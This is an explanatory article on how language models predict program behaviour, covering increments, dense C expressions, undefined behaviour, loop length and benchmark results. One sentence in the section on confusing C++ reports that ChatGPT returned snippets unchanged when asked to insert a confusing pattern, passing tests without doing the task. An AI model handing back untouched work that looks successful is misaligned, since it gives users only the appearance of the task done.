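# Why language models make errors on compound expressions, loops and branches in code, and what decomposition prompts do about it

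## What does it take to work out a program's behaviour without running it?

In research on language models, code reasoning means predicting what a program does from its text and input, without running it. Programmers do this whenever they review a change or look for a bug. A language model (a system trained to continue text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) has to do it when it explains or repairs code it cannot run, for example because the code is a fragment or its libraries are missing. Each statement changes some values and the next statement starts from the changed values, so an early mistake usually makes the later values wrong. Models from 2023 and 2024 often made mistakes, even on programs of a few lines. Current models make far fewer on such programs, but their accuracy still depends heavily on whether they may write out their steps, how long the program runs and exactly what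 they are asked.

### A four-pass example

This small program, in C-style notation, contains most of what causes trouble:

```
s = 0; i = 0;
while (i != 4) {
    if (i % 2 == 0) s += i++ * 2;
    else            s -= ++i;
}
```

The loop repeats as long as `i` is not equal to 4. The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division, so `i % 2 == 0` is true when `i` is even. That condition creates a branch, a point where the program goes one of two ways.

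A compound assignment such as `s += x` reads a variable, computes a new value and writes it back in one step. The increments `i++` and `++i` both add one to `i`, but `i++` yields the old value and `++i` yields the new one. So `s += i++ * 2` doubles the old value of `i`, adds the result to `s`, and leaves `i` one higher. An increment inside a larger expression is a known "atom of confusion", a small code pattern that makes human programmers misread code and that has a clearer equivalent. Here the equivalent is `s += i * 2; i += 1;`.

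The program state is the values of all variables at one moment of a run, in this case just the pair (i, s). It develops like this:

| Pass | i at the start | Branch | Effect on s | (i, s) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | even | adds 0 × 2 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | odd | subtracts 2 | (2, -2) |
| 3 | 2 | even | adds 2 × 2 | (3, 2) |
| 4 | 3 | odd | subtracts 4 | (4, -2) |

Now `i` is 4, the loop ends, and `s` is -2.

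A trace is the ordered record of executed statements and the state after each. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) writes traces as pairs of an action and a state. The first pass above would give the action `s += i++ * 2` and the state i = 1, s = 0. This record omits the steps inside the statement, including whether the program reads `i` before or after incrementing it.

Both variables have a loop-carried dependency, meaning that a later pass uses a value computed in an earlier one. `i` determines which branch runs and when the loop stops, while `s` only accumulates. If someone reads `i++` as `++i` in the first pass alone, that pass adds 2 instead of 0, every later value of `s` is 2 too high, and the final answer is 0. The same misreading in every pass where `i++` occurs gives 2. In both cases `i` still runs from 0 to 4, because `i++` and `++i` both add one, so the branches and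 the number of passes are correct. A different mistake, taking the even branch in the second pass, also ends with `s` at 2, so a wrong final value is not enough to identify which step went wrong.

Program analysis can also describe code without following one particular run. A control-flow graph is a diagram of a program's blocks of statements and the possible jumps between them; the example has six blocks (counting the exit) and seven jumps. An invariant is a statement about the variables that holds on every pass of a loop, such as "`s` is even" in the example. Checking this invariant would catch the mistake of subtracting 1 instead of 2 in the second pass, but it would miss both wrong answers above, since 0 and 2 are even.

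### How a language model answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No interpreter runs in the background, so the values of `i` and `s` exist only in the text and in the network's internal activity as it processes that text.

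If the model must answer at once, it has to work through all four passes before it writes the first token of its answer. With a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, it can write (1, 0), then (2, -2), and compute each new state from the one before. Each written step also lets it do more computation. Keeping the current state correct through a sequence of updates is called state tracking, and writing helps with it only as long as the written values are right. A model that writes (1, 2) after the first pass may carry out every remaining update correctly and still give the wrong answer, 0.

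A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train the model to do this, usually by rewarding correct final answers, and many providers let the user choose how much reasoning to allow.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) compares three ways of answering within a single model, which was trained on traces of more than 120 million Python functions that recorded the local variables after each line. On a test of short Python functions, the model predicted the correct output 66.6% of the time when it answered immediately, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace first, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the trace. An ordinary model hasn't been trained on this trace format, so the 87.7% figure can't be used to predict how much asking for a trace would help it.

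*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports much larger gaps for late-2026 models on harder programs, with tools and code execution disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with it off, although "off" for this model meant the provider's minimal setting. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 63.8% and 8.6%.

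Yet Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, found that reasoning models scored only about five points higher on average than counterparts with reasoning off, set low or never trained in. The prompts probably partly explain why the gap was so small. They gave every model a worked example and told it to go step by step, so even a model with reasoning off was instructed to write a chain of thought. A model with reasoning off is therefore not necessarily answering at once, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was.

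### What the tests ask

The commonest test is output prediction: give the program's exact result for a given input without running it. It is easy to grade, but it checks only the end of the run. Other tests ask about the middle. Put to the example, the main tasks look like this:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | What is s at the end? | -2 |
| Line coverage | Does `s -= ++i` ever run? | Yes |
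| State at a chosen line | What is s after the third pass? | 2 |
| Next line | i is 3 at the `if`. What runs next? | `s -= ++i` |
| Loop count | How many passes does the loop make? | 4 |
| Branch taken | Does the third pass take the even branch? | Yes |
| Program slice | Which statements can affect i at the end? | All except `s = 0` |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, arranged four of these questions in the order a programmer might ask them while debugging: does this line run, what value does the variable have after it, which line comes next, and what is the output? Each answer depends on the one before, because a line changes values only if it runs, the values determine the next branch, and the branches determine the output. A model that follows the run should therefore rarely fail an early question and pass a later one. GPT-4-Turbo,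 the best of the fifteen models tested in early 2024, scored 88.4% on coverage, 71.4% on values, 57.7% on the next line and 82.6% on output. Part of this uneven pattern comes from the questions themselves. Coverage is a yes-or-no question, so a guess is right half the time, while the next-line task favoured the last statement of a block, where the path is hardest to predict. Even so, it is odd that the model predicted the output correctly more often than the next line.

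*CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks models for loop counts, branch outcomes, and the value of a variable inside a loop and after it. It uses functions from real software projects, with the true values recorded by running the projects' tests. The loop questions cover only 105 Python samples, a small sample for fine comparisons. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* asks about points later in a run. In one case, a loop works through a string of 1,002 characters, and the model must give the values of three variables just before pass 502. On such long inputs, the strongest setting got 77.0% of final outputs right but 65.5% of the states inside the loop, though the second task also requires a structured answer with several values.

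A program slice, or more strictly a backward slice, is the set of statements that can affect a chosen variable at a chosen line. A static slice allows for every possible input, while a dynamic slice covers one run. In the example, the slice for `i` is nearly the whole program, because both increments sit inside statements that update `s`. Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues (2024), in *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked four models for slices of 100 Java programs. The best, GPT-4o, reached 60.8% accuracy on static slices and 59.7% on dynamic ones, though these 2024 models are now out of date.

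Questions about intermediate values matter because a model can predict a program's output correctly while getting some of the steps wrong. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 60 programming problems, each written in several equivalent versions. When answering directly, GPT-5 predicted every output of every version correctly for 84.6% of the problems, but it correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. With a chain of thought, it correctly answered 64.9% of those questions. The questions focused on nested loops and complicated conditions, which are harder than an average step, so the gap overstates how often a typical intermediate value is wrong. It is still too wide to treat a correct output as proof of correct steps.

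### CRUXEval and its scores

Most of the published numbers on output prediction come from one benchmark, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024). It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. The researchers gave Code Llama 34B the name of a standard Python operation on strings, lists or dictionaries, and asked it for five test inputs and a function that used the operation. The 800 were drawn from the roughly 102,000 functions this produced.

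Filters then removed anything long, random, slow or heavy on arithmetic, so that a good programmer could solve each remaining problem in a minute or so without notes. The final 800 problems are a random sample of what remained. The benchmark has two tasks, output prediction and input prediction. In input prediction, any input that produces the given output counts as correct.

In one of the sample problems, the code strips trailing `a`s from "xxxxaaee" and then trailing `e`s. The string ends in `e`, so the first step does nothing and the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the steps were reversed. It did far better overall with a chain of thought, but still failed all ten attempts on 54 of the 800 output problems.

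That was January 2024. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models with their default settings on 684 of the same programs, and the top of the scale had nearly filled up:

| Source | Model | Setting | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | Best open models | Answering at once | 44% |
| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Answering at once | 63% |
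| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 82% |
| *CWM*, 2025 | CWM | Reasoning | 94.3% |
| Spiess and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 Nano | Default | 96.8% |
| Spiess and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Default | 99.1% |
| Spiess and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Default | 99.1% |

Small models still score lower. The best small open model that Spiess and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, reached 67%. GPT-5.2's score drops by about twenty points when the inputs are altered.

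So leading models have nearly solved CRUXEval on its original inputs, and the claim that they cannot follow a ten-line Python function is out of date. But the benchmark is a poor guide to how they handle harder code. It doesn't test increments like `i++`, which Python lacks, and its functions have simple control flow. Cyclomatic complexity, the usual measure of control flow, is the number of jumps in a control-flow graph minus the number of blocks, plus two. The average CRUXEval function scores 2.4, according to Gao and colleagues, compared with 3 for the four-pass example.

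Liu and colleagues used nine such measures to sort problems into an easier and a harder group. Every program from the earlier benchmarks that they could classify fell into the easier group, while the harder problems came from real projects. Ten models averaged 72.3% on output prediction for the easier group and 36.1% for the harder one.

### Decomposition prompts

A decomposition prompt makes the model solve a task as a series of smaller, explicit steps or questions. "Think step by step" is the loosest version because it lets the model choose the steps. Stricter versions fix the steps in advance and take three forms.

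One kind of decomposition prompt asks the model to trace the run by giving the state after each statement, pass or block. The choice of step size determines how much of the run the trace shows. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a function that adds up the numbers from 0 to 999 and then doubles the total. A free-form answer describes the loop in words and gives 999,000. Their block-by-block trace treats the whole loop as one block and records the total after it, 499,500, before doubling. This provides an intermediate value to check but does not work through the loop's thousand passes. For the four-pass example, a pass-by-pass trace would be the last column of the state table.

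Another approach is to annotate the code. A state annotation is a comment that describes the variables at that point in the code, such as "`i` is odd here" beside the `else`. The user can write it or leave a blank for the model to fill in, as Liu and colleagues did at loops and branches. A similar approach is to rewrite the code. Rahmani split nested expressions into temporary assignments to make the hidden values visible. This turns `s += i++ * 2` into `old = i; i = i + 1; s = s + old * 2`, which removes the `i++` that a model might misread.

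The last is to split the analysis into questions that the model answers separately. Here the questions are which values `i` takes at the top of the loop (0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 at the exit), which branch each pass takes, and what each pass adds to `s`. The passes add 0, -2, 4 and -4, and these amounts can be summed to get -2 without tracking `s` through the loop.

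## Do increments and compound expressions mislead current models?

Increments and compound expressions probably don't mislead current models much on their own. Models from 2024 could get a single dense C expression wrong, though faulty grading made some of them look worse than they were. The most direct test of increments on 2026 models found no drop in accuracy, but it used only five snippets, so it could have missed a fairly common error. In real code, models have had the most trouble with arithmetic and function calls.

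### What a dense statement asks for

Precedence determines which operands each operator takes, so `2 - 4 / 2` means `2 - (4 / 2)`. Order of evaluation determines when each part is computed, which matters when one part changes something another part reads. Each operator yields a value, and some also have a side effect, which is a lasting change to a variable or memory. For example, `i++` has the side effect of changing `i`.

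The C expression `-~++*x--` packs five operators around one variable. Here `x` is a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of another value, and `*x` is the value at that address. The `~` operator flips every bit of a number, which turns n into -n - 1. The `--` on the right binds first and the other operators apply from right to left, so C reads the expression as `-(~(++(*(x--))))`. Suppose the value at the address is 5:

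| Operator | Value it yields | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| `x--` | The old address | `x` moves back one place |
| `*` | 5 | None |
| `++` | 6 | The stored value becomes 6 |
| `~` | -7 | None |
| `-` | 7 | None |

For any starting value v, the last three operators give v + 1, then -v - 2, then v + 2, so the answer is `*x + 2`, where `*x` is the value before the statement runs. Someone who forgets the `++` gets `*x + 1`.

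### How 2024 models did on it

The expression comes from *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024), a set of nearly 100 tests from Carlini's past conversations with language models. It appears in two versions. Both include an instruction to ignore side effects, and one also includes an instruction to think out loud.

In a results table from 2025, GPT-4o got 1 of 10 attempts right across the two versions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got none of 10. Four models released in early 2025 (DeepSeek's reasoning model, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) got 11 out of 12.

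Those figures exaggerate how bad the older models were. Another language model judges the answers, with instructions to pass `*x + 2` or an equivalent such as `v + 2`. It failed five of GPT-4o's saved attempts, although all five end in an expression with the right value. Three end in `*x + 2`, one in `val + 2`, and one in `-~(v + 1)`, which the rules exclude because it isn't simplified. Some runs also searched automatically for the text `*x + 2`. Those runs passed exact matches but still rejected "n+2" from a model that had defined n correctly.

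Models also made real mistakes. One model, told to think out loud, answered 1 twice, `x + 1` twice and `*x + 1` once. In three of those five attempts, it took "ignore side effects" as a reason to drop the increment. But the side effect of `++` is only the change to the stored value. The operator still yields a number one higher, which the rest of the expression uses. The question's wording may have caused some of these mistakes, but it can't explain the answer from Google's early Gemini Pro, which read `*` as multiplication and answered -20.

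### Expressions with no right answer

Some expressions that look like harder versions of the same puzzle have no correct answer. In C, `a = a++ + ++a` changes `a` three times, and the language does not fix the order of the changes. The C standard allows code to change a variable only once between two "sequence points", which are moments, such as the end of a statement, when all earlier side effects are complete. Code that breaks this rule has undefined behaviour, which means the standard places no requirement on what the program does. Two compilers can therefore produce different results without either being wrong.

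Java evaluates the operands from left to right, so if `a` starts at 1, the same line adds 1 and 3 and gives 4. The correct answer for the C version is that C doesn't define the result, so a model that answers 4 is wrong even though it added correctly.

Unspecified behaviour is milder, because the compiler must choose among permitted options, though it needn't document which. *obliv-clang* (2026), a paper on a C++ programming tool, notes that the order in which a C++ program evaluates an operator's operands is usually unspecified. If `f()` and `g()` each print a letter and return a fixed number, `f() + g()` may print the letters in either order, but the sum is the same. The statement `s += i++ * 2` from the four-pass example has neither problem, since it changes `s` and `i` once each and doesn't use `i` anywhere else.

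Ambiguous cases can make a benchmark unreliable. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) started with about 1,000 C files written to test CBMC, a program that checks whether C code has a given property. The researchers asked language models to make the same judgement, then read the responses by hand. Some files used uninitialized variables or behaved differently depending on the compiler version. For others, the prompt omitted settings that determined the answer.

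Only 179 files remained after filtering, and the models scored between 79% and 89% on them. The remaining errors included basic arithmetic, off-by-one array positions, and gaps in knowledge of C's standard library and memory layout. Misread increments aren't on the list, but the test wasn't designed to detect them.

### A 2026 pilot on confusing C++

Atoms of confusion, small code patterns that confuse programmers, are a good way to test for misreading because each has a clearer version that does the same thing. If a model gets the clear version right and the confusing one wrong, the pattern is the likely cause. The idea comes from experiments in which programmers worked out small snippets by hand, and some patterns raised their error rates by as much as 60%. The patterns are common, appearing about once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects.

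*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested this on language models in a pilot study. The researchers made pairs of snippets from three widely used C++ libraries, differing only in whether one atom was present. Each pair had to compile and pass the library's own tests. For output prediction, they used five samples per atom and three models: GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot, and Gemini Flash 3.5. The first two were the default models on the free plans. The prompts had no worked examples, and the paper doesn't report a reasoning setting.

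| Pattern | Confusing version | Clearer version | Correct out of five, clear → confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | `V1 = V2++;` | `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;` | No drop |
| Operator precedence | Logical operators mixed without brackets | The same with brackets | No drop |
| Comma operator | `V3 = (V1 += 1, V1);` | `V1 += 1; V3 = V1;` | No drop |
| Number encoding | `printf("%d", 013)` | `printf("%d", 11)` | ChatGPT 5 → 2, Copilot 5 → 4 |
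| Omitted braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | `if (V) { F(); } G();` | ChatGPT 5 → 4, Copilot 5 → 4 |
| Template restrictions | Older `enable_if` idiom | C++20 concepts | ChatGPT 4 → 2 |

The number encoding result is about octal literals. In C++, a leading zero means a number is in base 8, so `013` is 8 + 3, or 11. A model that ignores the zero reads it as 13. This is a mistake about notation, so carefully tracking the program state does not prevent it.

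Five samples are only enough to reveal a very large effect. A model that misread one increment in eight would still have about an even chance of getting all five right, and a perfect five is compatible with a true error rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. So "no drop" rules out a model that misreads most increments, but five samples could easily have missed occasional errors. Each fall from 5 to 4 reflects a single snippet and could be chance.

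Even the fall from 5 to 2 is weak evidence on its own. Only three snippets went from right to wrong. If the atom had no effect and changes were equally likely in either direction, all three would go that way one time in eight, and the study compared ten patterns across up to three models. The result is believable because the same mistake turned up in a different task. When van de Wetering and colleagues asked two of the models to explain 20 snippets per atom in words, accuracy was 100% for nearly every pattern but 90% for number encoding, again because the models read octal numbers as decimal.

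The explanation task is also easier to pass, because a model can correctly describe a function's purpose and control flow without computing the result of any line. A good explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model would predict the output correctly.

A third task asked ChatGPT and Copilot to insert or remove a given atom in 20 snippets without changing what the code did. The researchers checked separately whether the library's tests still passed and whether the model had made the requested change. The models were better at removing atoms than inserting them. They removed most kinds, including increments, so they can often rewrite a dense statement as simpler ones. They had trouble with conditional expressions, variables reused for a second purpose, and template restrictions.

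Inserting increments was among the harder requests. The researchers suggest that insertion requires a deeper understanding of the surrounding code, including the order of evaluation, while removal only requires recognising a familiar pattern and replacing it. That may be right, but a model that understands a pattern may also fail to insert it because the edit would make the code worse or because the code has no natural place for it. When asked to reuse variables in a confusing way, ChatGPT returned every snippet unchanged, and so passed all the tests without doing what was asked.

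So the evidence that increments alone cause errors in current models is weak. The pilot is too small to show that they cause none.

### When a model finds code surprising

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's perplexity with the brain activity of programmers reading the same code. Perplexity measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For one token, it is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave that token before seeing it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives a perplexity of 100.

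The perplexity of a sequence of n tokens with total probability P is (1/P)^(1/n), where the exponent 1/n adjusts for length. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 have a total probability of 0.01, so their perplexity is 10.

The researchers measured the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, on 72 pairs of Java snippets. One snippet in each pair contained an atom of confusion, and the other was a cleaner equivalent. In their example pair, the confusing version has a decrement inside a larger expression, and perplexity in that region peaks at 555, compared with 1 in the clean version. Across all pairs, perplexity was reliably higher at the atoms than at their clean counterparts.

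The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 programmers read the snippets while electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. The relevant signal appears over the front of the head roughly half a second after someone looks at something unexpected but plausible. In ordinary language, it occurs when a reader expects a sentence about a pearl necklace to end with "collection" and it ends with "birthday". In confusing snippets, the model's perplexity at the atom correlated moderately with the strength of this signal (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). In clean snippets, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

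This is good evidence that some of the same patterns are unusual to both models and people, but it doesn't show that the model gets them wrong, because the study didn't test whether the model could work out what any snippet computes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a token before seeing it. Programmers usually put increments in separate statements, so a well-trained model should give a low probability to one inside a sum. Once `V1++` is in the text, the model can still interpret it correctly, however unlikely the token was.

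Perplexity can also be high where the code isn't confusing. In the illustrative pair, the most surprising token had a perplexity of 2,661 in both versions, so the decrement didn't cause it. Names and types near the start of a snippet often score high because the model has no context yet. Abdelsalam and colleagues filtered those out when they built an automatic detector of confusing code. The detector overlapped with 64% of the known atoms, but it flagged almost as many regions in the clean snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115). The researchers point out that some of the clean code may be confusing too. Even so, a spike in perplexity is a reason to look at a line, but it cannot show that a model has misread it.

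### Single statements in real code

In CodeSense, Roy and colleagues gave each model 545 statements from Python projects and 497 from C projects, along with the variables' values just before each statement ran, and asked for the result. Of the five types of statement, arithmetic and function calls were the hardest. Comparisons and assignments of a constant were easier, but comparisons have only two possible answers, so guessing helps.

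The 14 models were from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the open ones were small. In a related test that gave only the function's inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini scored under 30% on single C statements, and no model scored above 50% on Python. On three consecutive statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 20% in Python and less than 10% in C. These figures are now out of date, and newer models would probably do better. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference on single statements, but it helped some models with loops.

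One function in the benchmark converts a date to a day number. A sample question asks for the value of `Yp = year + 4716` when `year` is 1907, a single addition that gives 6623. Later in the function, a single statement computes an intermediate day count, `jdn`, by adding the day of the month to two quotients, then subtracting 1,364 and a third quotient that contains another division. Each division uses the function `ifd`, which rounds down. The first quotient, for example, is `ifd(1461 * Yp, 4)`.

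For 3 July 1907, the statement becomes 2,419,050 + 122 + 3 - 1,364 - 51, which is 2,417,760. Evaluating the statement takes 13 operations, and an error in any of them can make the result wrong. But the statement changes only `jdn` and has no increment to misread. The function also doesn't define `ifd`, so a model given only this function must guess its meaning from the name. Some failures on real code therefore come from missing information.

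CodeSense has no category for increments and doesn't report C results separately for statements that contain `++`, so its low scores on C can't be attributed to increments. The slicing errors that Shahandashti and colleagues found most often at assignments can't be attributed to increments either.

Studies of models' written reasoning also find many errors in ordinary calculation. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorted the mistakes models made when simulating code into nine categories. One category, computation errors, includes faulty type conversions, miscounted lengths and mishandled special values such as "not a number". In another, the model works through the code correctly but reports a different final answer. A test that checks only the output can't distinguish this mistake from a misread statement. Long programs that contain only `+=` and `-=` pose a different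 problem, because the model has to carry values through every statement, even though each one is easy.

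## How does accuracy change as a loop runs longer?

Accuracy falls as loops run longer, even for the strongest models of late 2026. On a benchmark of mostly contest programs, the best setting got 93.0% of outputs right on short runs and 77.0% on long ones. It is less clear how much of that fall comes from the number of iterations, because longer runs usually involve larger numbers, different branches and longer answers.

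### The same loop, 5 times and 1,002 times

These figures come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, an October 2026 benchmark with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these programs, 340 solve hard contest problems, 30 are textbook algorithms, and one is a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The researchers ran the NetworkX routine on 30 different inputs.

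Each case has one program, a short input and a long input. Here is the core of one case, shortened and with new variable names:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in text:
    if ch == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

Each pass computes new values for `zeros` and `ones` from their old values, then adds the new value of `ones` to `total`. All three variables therefore have a loop-carried dependency. With the text "00110", the loop makes five passes and `total` goes 0, 1, 3, 5, 9.

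The researchers turned each case into four tasks:

| Task | Input | What the model must predict | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | "00110" (5 passes) | Final output | 9 |
| Long run | "01" repeated 501 times (1,002 passes) | Final output | 251502 |
| State inside the loop | The same long input | Variables just before pass 502 | total = 63250, ones = 500 |
| State after the loop | The same long input | Variables just after the last pass | total = 251502, ones = 2 |

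The short and long runs use the same program text. For the state tasks, the researchers added lines that print the chosen variables at the chosen moment and then stop the program. The model sees those lines too. In the original version of this case, the model also has to give the value of a third variable, which equals `ones` at both points.

### Results with reasoning on and off

Four models, run in a total of seven settings, answered each task in a fresh session without tools. The percentages below exclude the 49 of 11,200 requests that returned no response.

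| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | State inside | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
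| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With reasoning on, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four models is 11 points on short runs. On long runs the gap is 33 points, and 49 for the state inside the loop. A test with only short runs would make Qwen3.8-27B look almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning made a larger difference than anything else the researchers varied. Across all four tasks, turning it on raised accuracy by 33 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek and Qwen got almost none of the states right but got between 12% and 19% of the final outputs right, probably because some programs print an answer short enough to guess. A model can rarely guess several exact intermediate values.

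The researchers also compared each setting's answers to the short and long runs of the same Python program. Of the 2,397 pairs of answers, 528 were right on the short run and wrong on the long run, and 147 were the reverse, so accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the long runs. Resampling whole programs gave a 95% interval of 12.1 to 20.1 points for this drop.

About four fifths of the net loss came from the settings with reasoning on, which lost 339 correct answers and gained 26. The settings with reasoning off lost 189 and gained 121, but they had fewer correct answers to lose. Each setting answered each question only once, and a model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

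The NetworkX routine was by far the hardest program. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and all 6 were about final outputs. The other six settings produced no correct answers. One routine isn't enough to judge library code in general.

### What else changes with the input

In the example above, the long run has about 200 times as many passes as the short one, its additions involve numbers in the hundreds of thousands, and its answer has six digits instead of one. But the long text is completely regular, so it is possible to skip the passes altogether.

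On the alternating text, every "1" sets `ones` to 2, and the successive "0"s set it to 0, 2, 4 and so on. After m repetitions of "01", the total is therefore

(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 2(m − 1)) + 2m = m(m − 1) + 2m = m(m + 1).

For m = 501, that is 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that finds this formula needs one multiplication instead of 1,002 passes. An irregular text of the same length would probably be much harder. Knowing a relation of this kind doesn't guarantee a right answer, since accuracy barely changed in a small separate trial that supplied one with each program.

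So the number of passes is a poor measure of how much work a question takes, and the benchmark can't isolate its effect because the researchers did not run a version that changed only the number of passes. They also did not measure how often the short and long runs took the same branches. The state tasks add other differences, including the extra code and the structured answers.

The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as a bad addition, a lost variable or a copying mistake. With high reasoning, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B broke the required answer format in about a quarter of their responses, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers still gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, but they had no record of whether a response had hit a length limit. Some of the fall in accuracy for those two models could therefore come from unfinished answers.

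One natural explanation is that errors grow with the total amount of information a model has to keep correct. The researchers measured this amount as cumulative state load:

L = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_T|

Here |S_t| is the size of the program state at step t, and T is the number of steps. If each value counts as one unit and each pass as one step, a loop that keeps three values through 1,000 passes has a load of 3,000. A loop that adds one item to a list on each pass has a load of 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500.

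When the researchers pooled all the tasks, a higher load usually went with more errors in the Python programs. But long runs and state tasks have high loads by design, and they are also harder for the other reasons above. The researchers therefore analyzed 8,721 Python answers, adjusting for the task, the model setting, the length of the run and the largest state it reached. After adjustment, each doubling of the load multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.01. If higher load itself caused errors, this figure should have been above 1.

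That result is weak evidence against the explanation because load, run length and peak size rise together so closely that the analysis can hardly separate their effects. The analysis also mostly compares different programs within the same task, so it doesn't contradict the fall in accuracy when one program gets a longer input.

### Length without loops

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of length more cleanly, by giving 15 open models written lists of arithmetic steps, such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂", with no loops or branches. Average accuracy fell from 63% on lists of 5 steps to 20% on lists of 95.

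Larger numbers explain at most part of the overall fall in accuracy. Long lists can also produce huge numbers, especially when they contain many multiplications, but accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

Ten of the models usually showed their steps, so the researchers could find the first mistake. On 5-step lists, these models got through an average of 89% of the steps before going wrong. On 95-step lists, they got through 28%, or about 27 steps. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake at every length. Using the wrong value or skipping a step rose from 22.5% of first mistakes to 36.3% as the lists got longer.

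Many of the incorrect responses had no readable final answer, rather than a miscalculated one. These made up 29% of incorrect responses at 5 steps and 43% at 95 steps. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial models and do not claim that their results carry over to code. Still, their study is better evidence than the October benchmark that length alone causes errors, at least in open models.

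A loop is harder to follow than a written list because the model must also keep track of which pass it is on. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models received a path through a Python program with each pass of the loop numbered. Without the numbers, most of the models reasoned less accurately about the loops. The exception was Qwen3-235B, which did about as well either way.

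Predicting the number of passes correctly doesn't guarantee correct variable values either. The older models that Roy and colleagues tested on real code predicted how many passes a loop makes more accurately than the values of variables inside or after it. Sometimes the number is written in the code, as in `range(100)`, and the models reliably identified it in those cases.

### Older models and short loops

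Models from 2023 and 2024 already had trouble with much shorter loops. In *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning*, Liu and Jabbarvand (2025) analysed how well six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicted the outputs of 1,450 Python programs. Their tool, ExeRScope, labels the constructs in each program, then runs the program to count loop iterations. For every model, longer loops had a moderate to strong correlation with fewer correct predictions.

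The models also did better on `if` statements than on loops, and they did worst on nested constructs, such as a loop inside another loop. Nesting is hard to separate from length, because a ten-pass loop inside another ten-pass loop runs its body a hundred times. The comparison is also between different programs, and those with long loops may be hard for other reasons.

In their ExeRScope analysis, Liu and Jabbarvand found a similar correlation for the cyclomatic complexity of a program's control flow. The October 2026 benchmark showed no consistent correlation within its tasks. This may be because ExeRScope combined easy collections such as CRUXEval with harder ones, so its correlation may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the collections.

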